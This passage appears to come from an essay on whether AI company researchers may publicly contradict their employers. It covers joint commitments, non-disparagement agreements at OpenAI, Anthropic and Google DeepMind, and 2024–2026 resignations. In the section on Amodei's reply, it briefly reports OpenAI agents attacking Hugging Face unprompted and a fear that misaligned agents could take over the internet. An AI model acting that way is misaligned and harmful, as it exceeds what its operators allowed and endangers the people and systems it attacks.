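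If she speaks without the disclaimer, she breaks the commitment, and danger to the public may seem to justify that easily. Suppose she thinks there is a 2 percent chance of a release that kills 100,000 people, and that a warning from her would reduce it to 1.998 percent. The warning would save two lives in expectation, which matters far more than irritating seven colleagues.

This calculation compares speaking only with silence, but Ruth could also give her forecast with a disclaimer, which would probably achieve nearly all of the same reduction. To justify leaving the disclaimer out, she would have to show that doing so does noticeably more good. A forecast without one might get a bigger headline, but partly because readers would mistake her opinion for her team's, or a 20 percent estimate for certainty. Journalists who discovered the mistake would trust her less next time. Danger to the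 public is therefore an excellent reason for her to speak, but it is usually a poor reason to drop the disclaimer.

Occasionally she has no chance to give a preamble. Suppose the chair says to the panel, "Hands up if you think today's methods will work on much stronger models." If Ruth raises her hand, she misleads the audience about her opinion on a matter that could affect their safety. If she keeps it down, she contradicts her team, possibly in front of others from the company. She should keep it down. On Gilbert's account, this breaches a real obligation to her teammates, and any of them would be entitled to complain. But a breach of a few seconds does them very little harm, and she can explain how her view differs from the team's as soon as she gets the microphone.

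## Whether silence can be bought: non-disparagement agreements at AI companies

If Ruth breaks her joint commitment on the panel, her seven teammates can reproach her, but the commitment gives them no stronger sanction. A company can put far more pressure on her. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares worth millions of dollars.

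### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

The practice went back to at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong dated 30 May 2024. OpenAI gave departing staff a "general release", in which people typically give up legal claims against a former employer. OpenAI's also contained a non-disparagement agreement with no end date. It barred them from criticizing the company or doing anything else that might damage its finances or reputation. Anyone who signed became personally liable for such damage, with no upper limit.

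Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, made the terms public on 17 May 2024. She reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024). If a reporter asked about safety, a former employee could not safely reply, "I signed something, so I can't discuss that," and had to change the subject or find some other excuse.

Departing employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. OpenAI could cancel the shares or stop the owner from selling them, which is nearly as bad when the shares don't trade on a stock exchange. Employees who signed could also lose all their shares if they later broke the agreement. In two cases that Piper reviewed for a second article, departing employees had seven days to decide whether to sign.

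Most people probably signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance and left in April 2024, refused. He guessed that the nearly $2 million in shares he was risking made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to say what he thought of the company, though he still could not publish secrets because of the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

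The day after Piper's first article, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling it. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that he also said he hadn't known about this and should have. Piper's second article, discussed in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, made his claim not to have known harder to believe, because it showed his signature on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, since busy executives do sign papers they haven't read closely, but these papers governed most of what his staff owned.

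OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it wouldn't have needed to if everyone gave in. Someone who signed in 2021 to protect $3 million would have kept quiet for three years whether or not OpenAI would have taken the money.

### The release notices and their gaps

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI began to undo the arrangement. In a memo, it promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms and not to cancel the vested equity of former employees, even those who, like Kokotajlo, had refused to sign.

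OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, in which it had also promised not to criticise the employee. Some observers guessed that these mainly involved the people who had left to found Anthropic, but OpenAI didn't say.

A comment on *OpenAI Fallout*, another LessWrong post, pointed to a second gap. OpenAI had not said it was writing to *all* former employees. If it had left out a few prominent safety researchers, they still could not have said so, and the headlines would have been the same. The commenter was speculating and had no evidence that OpenAI had left anyone out. Still, it was odd to end a secret agreement with a private memo, when OpenAI could have removed the doubt by stating publicly that nobody was still bound except a stated number of people with mutual agreements.

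### What Anthropic acknowledged

That summer Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked at least one employee to sign a non-disparagement agreement and keep it secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the forum in July 2024, acknowledging that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He accepted that this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and said that the company had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June.

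McCandlish denied that Anthropic had ever tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, and Habryka had not accused it of doing so. This is an important difference from OpenAI, because an Anthropic employee who refused to sign would have lost severance pay they had not yet earned rather than equity they already had.

McCandlish was less clear about secrecy. He wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that the company regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka answered that the wording he knew of was perfectly clear and forbade people to mention the clause. When Habryka pressed him, McCandlish replied that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement of this kind, which comes close to admitting that it had.

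*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a critic's charge that Anthropic began removing its non-disparagement terms only after the public had criticised OpenAI. The dates fit, since Anthropic began nine days after OpenAI's memo, but they don't show whether it acted out of embarrassment or simply hadn't thought about the clause before. Either way, Anthropic's staff also benefited from Piper's articles.

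### Where the companies stood in late 2026

Since OpenAI and Anthropic cut back their use of non-disparagement terms, the newest case has come from Google DeepMind in Britain. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She then criticised Google in public despite having signed a lifetime non-disparagement agreement. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, writes that Liguori had always been ready to lose her job, but found the prospect of a lawsuit from Google "different".

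Colleagues checked their employment contracts and found similar clauses, according to Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026). Google's published 2024 code of conduct had seemed to allow personal opinions, so anyone relying on it would have been misled about what the company's British researchers could say.

Google partly gave way within weeks. An executive told British staff in early November that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), new recruits will no longer face restrictions after they leave, but existing contracts remain unchanged. If Ruth had joined Google DeepMind in London three years ago, she could now apparently resign and say "one chance in five" without fear of a lawsuit. The concession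 wouldn't protect her if she said it on a panel while still working there.

Outsiders have even less to go on at Meta and xAI, which were still keeping their whistleblowing policies private in January.

Companies have also tried to limit what outsiders say. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a more respectable reason than avoiding criticism, but if staff and evaluators both need the company's permission to speak, the public has few other people to ask.

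### What the ban adds to confidentiality

Even long after Ruth left, her confidentiality agreement would usually stop her from describing the failed test, and companies can already sue over damaging falsehoods. A non-disparagement agreement mainly adds a ban on true statements and opinions that reveal nothing confidential.

Suppose Ruth has left her company and reads in a newspaper that it released a model before finishing its safety tests. She says on the radio that this was reckless. The article was public, and a university professor could say the same without worrying. But under terms like OpenAI's, Ruth could be liable for any business the company lost as a result. She might even break the agreement without criticising anyone, for example by advising a hospital to buy a rival's model.

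Her forecast would be just as risky, because "I'd give the methods one chance in five" is unflattering even though it reveals no secret. She could share a favorable forecast, such as "four chances in five", with anyone.

Companies have honest reasons for wanting non-disparagement terms. They seldom know which departing employees will be bitter, and they often can't answer a one-sided story without discussing someone's performance or inviting a lawsuit. Even winning a case over a false accusation costs money. An employer in another industry said in an online discussion that its severance terms had probably prevented some unfair attacks. That may well be true, though the employer would have had trouble telling unfair attacks from accurate criticism it disliked.

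### How the contract differs from a joint commitment

On Gilbert's theory, agreements are joint commitments, so an employee who signs a non-disparagement agreement on leaving becomes jointly committed with the company. But this commitment to keep quiet works very differently from Ruth and her teammates' commitment to believe something as a body.

Ruth owes it to her seven teammates to be restrained in what she says about the team's view. They may like her, and some may share her doubts. Under an exit agreement, she would owe silence to the company, which could sue her for speaking even if all seven teammates wanted her to speak.

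They also come about in different ways. The eight committed themselves openly, and all took on the same obligation. An employee leaving OpenAI signed alone, under a deadline, and couldn't afterwards discuss the agreement with others who had signed. Unless the agreement was mutual, only the employee gave up the right to criticise. The clauses at Google DeepMind were in employment contracts, which people sign when they are keen to start a job and can hardly know what they will later want to say about it.

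A personal disclaimer satisfies Gilbert's rule for joint commitments, which prevents people from misrepresenting the group's view. A non-disparagement agreement would still prohibit saying "Speaking personally, I think the company is careless," because that is criticism, and a company that buys silence wants to keep the opinion itself from reaching the public.

Ruth's obligation and an exit agreement also differ in how a person can be released. Ruth's teammates can release her together, and she can apparently free herself by resigning, whereas an exit agreement only begins to matter once someone resigns. The agreement doesn't weaken as the facts change, but the company can cancel it at any time, as OpenAI did with a memo. An announcement that the company won't enforce the terms is less secure, because the promise is still in the contract and a future executive might decide to enforce it.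 A conscientious former employee might also feel bound by the promise even if nobody intends to enforce it.

### Whether a promise made under financial threat binds

Suppose Ruth's company makes her redundant and offers her $30,000 that it doesn't owe her, provided she never criticises it. If she refuses, she still keeps her shares and the salary she has earned. She takes the money, and a month later she publishes an essay about her manager's bad temper. She has cheated, because she was free to decide that the money was worth more to her than the essay, and the company kept its side of the bargain.

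Employees leaving OpenAI were in a different position, because the company was threatening to take what they had already earned. Refusing would have left them far worse off than if it had never proposed the agreement. If someone finds your bicycle and won't return it until you promise never to criticize him, he has given you nothing in exchange, and it is hard to see why you should keep the promise.

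Defenders of the agreement have two replies. The first is that staff never fully owned the shares, because company documents gave the company wide powers over them. This would be a good reply if staff had understood those powers when they accepted shares as part of their pay. But Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and most of his staff presumably thought so too.

The other reply is that these were well-paid adults who could hire lawyers, and Kokotajlo showed that it was possible to refuse. People often make binding promises under severe pressure. A family that sells its house cheaply to pay for an operation still has to hand over the keys. But the buyer didn't cause the illness, whereas OpenAI created the pressure on its departing staff and then benefited from it. Kokotajlo's willingness to risk most of his family's wealth also doesn't show that everybody else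 consented freely.

Gilbert would probably say that a former employee who signed a non-disparagement agreement still owes OpenAI something, just as Gilbert thinks Jack owes something to the robber he made a promise to at gunpoint. Lefkowitz would probably disagree. The dispute makes little practical difference, since even Gilbert doesn't think morality requires Jack to keep his promise.

Even a fairly bought promise of silence has limits. A year after taking the $30,000, Ruth learns that her old company is about to release a much stronger model, relying on the methods that failed her test. She can sell her own interest in speaking, but the people the model might harm were not party to the deal. If Lackey is right that an expert sometimes has a duty to object, accepting a payment doesn't release Ruth from that duty, just as it wouldn't release a lifeguard from the duty to rescue a swimmer.

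The company might answer that Lackey's duty usually leaves people some choice about when to object, and that plenty of others can warn the public. This is reasonable if only Ruth took the money, but it fails if the company bought the same promise from everyone who saw the test, because each of them could then point to the others even though all of them had agreed to stay silent.

So the promise about the manager's temper binds her, but a promise of silence about a serious danger doesn't, or at most gives her a weak reason to stay quiet, which the danger easily outweighs. If she speaks, she should probably offer to repay the $30,000, since the company paid for silence it won't get. A departing employee who signed under OpenAI's terms would have nothing to repay. Whether a court would enforce either promise is a separate question, but fear of a lawsuit can silence even people who would win.

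### How people tried to show they were free to speak

When a contract makes critics very unlikely to speak, outsiders learn almost nothing from their silence. OpenAI's agreement was worse than an ordinary ban because it was secret, so outsiders didn't know to discount the silence of former staff. It also forbade criticism but not praise. If twelve of twenty departing employees thought the company careless and eight thought it careful, and all of them said whatever their contracts allowed, the public would have heard only the eight favourable opinions.

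The ban was a particular problem when people left for jobs that required independent judgement of OpenAI. Beth Barnes left to found METR, the non-profit evaluator. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that she had signed the secret release. She had assumed OpenAI couldn't really mean to sue people for reasonable or true statements, and later legal advice suggested the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. She had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before, partly so that nobody would suspect a conflict of interest. Her account suggests the clause didn't greatly worry her, but other signatories may have read it more literally.

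The "canaries" in the post's title are named after a trick that internet services use. A service regularly publishes a statement that it has received no secret demand for its users' data. If it receives such a demand, it can't say so, but it can stop publishing the statement, and attentive readers will notice. Former OpenAI staff could similarly announce that they were under no non-disparagement agreement, which anyone under one could not truthfully do.

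Several did so. One wrote that he had left before any of his equity vested and had never signed such an agreement. A play-money prediction market, *Which of the names below will I receive significant evidence are NOT bound*, let people bet on who else would turn out to be free of one. Its creator apologised for phrasing the question in the negative, explaining that people bound by a secret agreement could hardly provide evidence of it. Chris Painter, a colleague of Barnes at METR who was on the list, said he had never owned OpenAI equity or, to his knowledge, been in any non-disparagement agreement with the company.

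Outsiders learn a good deal from such statements about the people who make them, but how much they learn about everyone else depends on how many free people post one. In a hypothetical group of 200 former employees, 100 are bound and 100 are free. If 70 of the free ones post a statement, 130 people remain silent and 100 of those are bound, so the chance that a silent person is bound rises from 50 to 77 percent. If only ten post, it rises to 53 percent. Many people never post about their contracts because they are busy, private, or don't read the forum where the statements are being collected.

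The trick also has a legal weakness. Internet services rely on the idea that a government can forbid them to speak more easily than it can force them to lie. A private contract might not have the same limit, and in principle it could require a departing employee to claim to be free of any agreement. But it is hard to imagine a company suing a former employee for not telling that lie. Vague wording is a more likely problem. "I have no agreement with OpenAI that stops me criticising it" doesn't cover other employers, and an undated statement may be out of date. Someone who is free of any contract may still own shares and not want to lower their value, so it helped that Barnes and Painter mentioned their equity too.

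A company can spare its former staff all this by letting them reveal that they signed such a clause, as Anthropic now does. A former employee can then tell a journalist who asks whether such a clause is the reason for their silence.

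## What happened when staff disagreed in public, 2024 to 2026

Several people have publicly criticised the AI companies they worked for, and a few did so without resigning. Their colleagues' reactions are evidence about Gilbert's theory. If the theory is right, people who have settled on a view as a group will take offence when someone flatly contradicts it, and will feel entitled to rebuke that person. They will mind much less if the speaker presented the opinion as personal, had already left, or never joined in the view.

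These critics objected to different kinds of things. Ruth doubts a stated assumption. Another employee might accept all of her company's published assumptions but think it spends too little on safety, which is a dispute about priorities. A third might object only to a single decision, such as the launch of one product.

### Resignations before September 2026

Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligent systems until May 2024. On 17 May, the day Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements, he wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman replied, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks.

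Two researchers resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, wrote in the *New York Times* that she had left over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that the company would eventually face pressure to exploit what users had confided to the chatbot, though she did not think advertising was wrong in itself.

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, posted a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, including AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". The American Bazaar took this as a hint that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its public statements. He may have meant that, but he said the same of himself and of society, and he named no decision that Anthropic had got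 wrong and didn't clearly contradict the company.

### A dismissal with two explanations

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that she had opposed the company's plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT, partly because she doubted that it could keep this content away from teenagers. According to the newspaper, OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised at work.

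Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Employers sometimes invent a reason to fire a critic, but critics can also commit misconduct, and an employer who discovers it can't ignore it just because the dismissal will look bad.

Her case differs from the others because she objected inside the company, where defenders of internal dissent want objections to stay, and the public heard about it only after she lost her job. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, colleagues who knew only that she had objected and was gone may have become more careful about what they said in meetings.

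### A statement that the executives signed

In July 2026, employees of several competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about the automation of AI research. They warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By the end of the month, 1,171 people had signed the statement.

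The statement is hard to call dissent. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Leike, now an Anthropic employee, signed too. The statement also didn't contradict what the companies had published. Google DeepMind's core assumptions already include the possibility that automated research could set off accelerating growth. The signatories asked for the means to slow down but didn't ask anyone to do so, and they blamed competitive pressure rather than any one company's choices.

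Some signatories added much sharper comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that no single company or country was willing to leave. According to a note above the comments, all of them are personal and don't necessarily represent any company's views. A junior researcher could thus agree with the executives in the statement and go further in a personal comment below it.

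The statement is also more plausibly a joint commitment than most company safety documents are. Everyone who signed had seen the text, chose to add their name and could look up the other signatories. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said one reason he signed was that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. If a signatory called the request foolish a week later, the others could fairly say, "But you signed it." An OpenAI researcher who signed might therefore owe more to an Anthropic researcher who also signed than to an OpenAI colleague who had only read the same company website.

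### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

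Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He suggested that the solution might require costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. He also called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

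The researcher disclosed no failed test or broken rule. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he never called the companies' safety work fake, though he thought it inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it. He told Mills (2026), in an interview for *Scoop* the next day, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

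This makes him more like Ruth than like a typical whistleblower, but the claim he rejected was about strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's founding idea as a "race to the top": Anthropic builds AI carefully, succeeds commercially, and so pushes its rivals to compete on safety. Coxon thinks Anthropic's place in the race makes it part of the danger, which contradicts a stated assumption. He used no disclaimer, but he hardly needed one, since he began by saying he had resigned and nobody could have taken him for a company spokesman.

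The posts raise a different problem about what he owed his colleagues. He wrote that AI's own builders sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade, and that executives express fear privately but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. These are reports of other people's opinions, some apparently given in private, so no disclaimer could have turned them into remarks about his own views. Defenders of internal dissent expect this kind of disclosure to make managers less candid. But if executives were telling the public something milder than what they told their staff, that was worth knowing.

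### What it cost him

Coxon told Mills that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and needed six for any of his shares to vest. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account of the affair, cites a report that he joined only in July, so the four months are in dispute. Either way, he left without Anthropic shares when the company was about to list at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

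Kokotajlo had risked shares he had already earned, whereas Coxon gave up shares he could have had by waiting, and Anthropic took nothing from him. His sacrifice answers the familiar suspicion that talk of extinction is marketing meant to make a company's product seem terrifyingly powerful. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could have given him a reason to attack Anthropic, but he attacked OpenAI as well.

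Critics were also suspicious of the timing. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and three accounts that specialise in AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Coxon had evidently planned the announcement with some care, which helps explain why it spread so fast but doesn't make it less true.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

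Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon on X. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

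Hubinger switched from "we" to "I personally" just before he gave the number, as a party should under Gilbert's rule when giving an opinion of their own. The rest of the reply has no disclaimer, and on her account it might not need one. If people at Anthropic are jointly committed to the belief that AI could kill everyone, Hubinger was stating the group's view. But he may have meant only that he and most of his colleagues each believe it.

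It is hard to find anything his employer, Anthropic, has published that his remark about the missing plan contradicts, however damning the remark sounds. Anthropic has never claimed to know how to align superintelligence. In its 2023 document on safety, it left open whether the problem can be solved at all, and its later reassurance about sabotage covers only current models. Ruth's company has flatly announced that its methods will scale, so she can't assume her managers would take a similar remark as calmly.

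Journalists also made Hubinger's claims stronger than he had. He wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track", which leaves open whether it was. Stanciuc paraphrased this as saying that the company "is not on a path to finding" a plan. The summary of paddo's post changed his estimate from "the next decade" to "this decade", which cuts the period from ten years to about four. Ruth could word her forecast carefully on the panel and still find a blunter version in the next day's headlines.

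Even Hubinger's estimate was less unusual than the reaction suggested, and his reply made news more because of his job than because of the number. Nolan compares the estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10 percent.

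Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, was more careful to say at the start that he was posting in a personal capacity and not on behalf of Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior staff tend to worry about this more than junior staff do. He blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the fact that the work goes on regardless. He also wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align their systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

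The last of these is close to what Ruth might say. The disclaimer covers it better than it covers the remark about senior employees, which is a claim about what other people think. Marks's colleagues could object that he should not have reported their fears, although any who had such fears might have been glad that somebody reported them.

Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as Marks had, according to paddo. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that this was a time for "extreme caution", and two members of OpenAI's safety staff posted in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down. There is no public report that either company punished any of them. Anthropic officially commented that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, which could be true even if it had no plan for superintelligence.

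### Amodei's reply

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts. He wrote that Anthropic had always tried to put caution before speed, but that he had become convinced this wasn't enough and that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet.

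The day after the essay appeared, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying about AI's risks, "For too long the industry lied." Taken at face value, that charge is harsher than Coxon's complaint that executives soften their language for the press.

Amodei's proposals differ from Coxon's. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to check that they do, but he says this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He set out three steps.

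1. Every leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

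*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. If this works, the public will depend less on what employees who doubt their company are willing to post. An evaluator can also examine a failed test like Ruth's without her having to leak it.

Critics thought Amodei had admitted the danger but kept his power. Coxon had written that nobody should launch the final stage of AI development "from a private company's Slack". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive deplored. The objection is a fair criticism of the first step, which Anthropic chose for itself. But Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other companies,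 and neither of his other steps would work without them.

Coxon probably did not change Anthropic's policy in four days, because Amodei had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and the company had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The resignation may still have affected the timing or the tone. After 12 September, Anthropic employees who wanted faster AI development, rather than those who wanted it to slow down, were the ones disagreeing with the chief executive.

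Two months later, in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of developers and governments. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Coxon, who resigned because he thought developers and governments were making bad choices, would presumably agree.

### Views attributed to Anthropic's staff

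The November 2026 dispute began on the 25th, when Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) describes how Amodei rejected the idea the same day. He said that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He opposed handing government over to AI, but thought letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug was often clearly desirable. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

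The report gave the employees' opinion without identifying them. Readers could not tell whether "some" meant five people or five hundred, or whether any of them had said they were speaking only for themselves. Without seeing such a disclaimer, many readers probably took "some Anthropic employees think" to mean roughly "Anthropic thinks", and colleagues who disagreed would have had good reason to be annoyed. The company was six days into trading on the stock market, and its shares fell below their offer price that day, although nobody has shown that the report was the cause.

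### The cases compared

| Case | Still employed? | Personal disclaimer? | What the person contradicted | Reaction of colleagues and company | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | No | No, but he had resigned | A priority: products over safety | Altman partly agreed | His job; he soon had another |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI, January 2026 | Until OpenAI dismissed her | Not needed; she objected internally | A decision: erotic chat | OpenAI denied any link with her dismissal | Her job, for disputed reasons |
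| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | No | No, but he had resigned | Nothing specific | No known public rebuke | His job |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | No | No, but she had resigned | A decision: advertising | No known public rebuke | Her job |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Yes | On the comments | At most a priority: speed | Executives signed too | None known |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | No | No, but he had resigned | A stated assumption: that joining the race makes it safer | Colleagues and Amodei largely agreed | His job and unvested shares |
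| Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | Yes | On his estimate only | No published claim | Amodei soon voiced similar fears | None known |
| Marks, Anthropic, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | No published claim | No known public rebuke | None known |
| Unnamed staff, Anthropic, November 2026 | Yes, by Axios's account | Unknown | A priority: human control | Amodei rejected the view | None known |

Nobody in the table matches Ruth's case, in which someone helps settle a technical claim and then, while still employed, tells the public that the claim is probably false. Most objected to what their company was doing, or said that the danger was as great as the company had acknowledged it could be in its own documents. Coxon came closest to attacking a published assumption, but he had already left his company.

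### Whether colleagues reacted as Gilbert predicts

The people who stayed mostly marked their opinions as personal, while those who had resigned didn't. Gilbert's theory would predict this, but there are more ordinary explanations. Someone who has just resigned clearly isn't speaking for the company. Current staff also had legal reasons to be careful, because a remark that sounded official could have caused trouble while Anthropic was preparing its share offering. Marks therefore had good reason to include his disclaimer even if he owed his colleagues nothing.

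The public record contains almost none of the rebukes that would be appropriate under Gilbert's theory. No colleague is known to have told Coxon, "We settled this." Critics attacked him over how long he had worked at Anthropic and who had helped him with publicity. These criticisms concern his credibility, not what he owed anyone, and a stranger could make them as easily as a colleague.

Gilbert has several ways to explain this. Coxon had left, and after four months on a pretraining team he may never have been a party to the company's strategy. His colleagues may have rebuked him privately. The summer's security incidents may have changed circumstances so much that nobody felt bound by older, more reassuring statements. And colleagues can't take offence when someone contradicts a belief they don't hold. Each is plausible, but together they make the theory compatible with almost any reaction,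 so the case is weak evidence for it.

A simpler theory, that people get angry when a critic is wrong, unfair or harmful to their interests, explains the reaction about as well, since many at Anthropic thought Coxon was right. To choose between the two theories, one would need someone who contradicted a shared view that their colleagues still held, once with a disclaimer and once without. The affair does count against the assumption that staff of a safety-minded company will treat public criticism of it as betrayal, because some Anthropic staff wrote to say that the criticism was accurate.

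It also shows how little outsiders could have learned from the earlier silence. By Hubinger's and Marks's accounts, fear of extinction was common at Anthropic, but it became conspicuous only after a departing colleague had spoken. Until then, an outsider might have concluded that Anthropic's staff were less worried, because, as Nolan notes, the company had largely avoided public resignations of this kind, which were mostly aimed at OpenAI. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the change a preference cascade, in which people reveal opinions they had kept quiet once they see others doing so. Outsiders should therefore avoid counting each reply to Coxon as a separate warning, since some might not have appeared that autumn if he had stayed another two months.

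### The cases that nobody hears about

Publicity is a poor guide to how much somebody has revealed. Fortune (2026) reports that more senior people had given much the same warning as Coxon at least four times since 2023. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days by paddo's count, against about 1 million for Sharma's and 6 million for Leike's, though it didn't contain proportionally more information than Leike's.

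Selective reporting can make speaking out look more dangerous than it is. Suppose 100 employees criticise their companies in public and 30 are punished. Journalists report two thirds of the punishments, because a dismissal is a good story, but only one in twenty of the cases of unpunished critics. Readers then hear of 20 critics who were punished and three or four who weren't, and would put the chance of punishment at about 85 percent when it was 30 percent.

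The record of public disagreement can also make speaking out look safer than it is, because people who expect trouble keep quiet. Hubinger and Marks both led teams, and their chief executive had signed a public statement about the same danger six weeks earlier. Their experience doesn't show that a new researcher would be fine if her visa depended on her job and her company's executives had signed nothing.

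The record is also biased towards alarm. A researcher who thinks the company exaggerates the danger rarely announces his resignation in a series of posts, and journalists would be less interested if he did. Ruth would learn most from cases that are even less newsworthy. For example, a researcher has probably told forty people at a workshop that she personally doubts her company's forecast, then gone to her team meeting the next morning. Only her colleagues would know whether they minded.

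## What the law protects when an employee disagrees in public

Suppose Ruth works in California and is considering three things she might say on her panel.

1. "I think our stated assumption is false."
2. "Our tests show a danger we have not disclosed."
3. "We broke a rule."

Disagreeing in public sounds safer than reporting a violation or a danger, because it accuses nobody and reveals no secret, but it usually has the least legal protection. Legislators wrote whistleblower laws mostly for people who report violations. They have sometimes extended these laws to people who report dangers, but seldom to people who merely disagree. Most of these laws also protect reports to a regulator or a manager rather than statements to a conference audience.

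### Dismissal for an opinion

The First Amendment restricts what the government may do about speech, so it doesn't bind Ruth's employer, a private company. Nearly everywhere in the United States, such a company can fire an employee at any time for any reason that no contract or statute prohibits. If it fires Ruth for saying "one chance in five" the day before, by default she has no legal claim against it, even if she was right and used a disclaimer.

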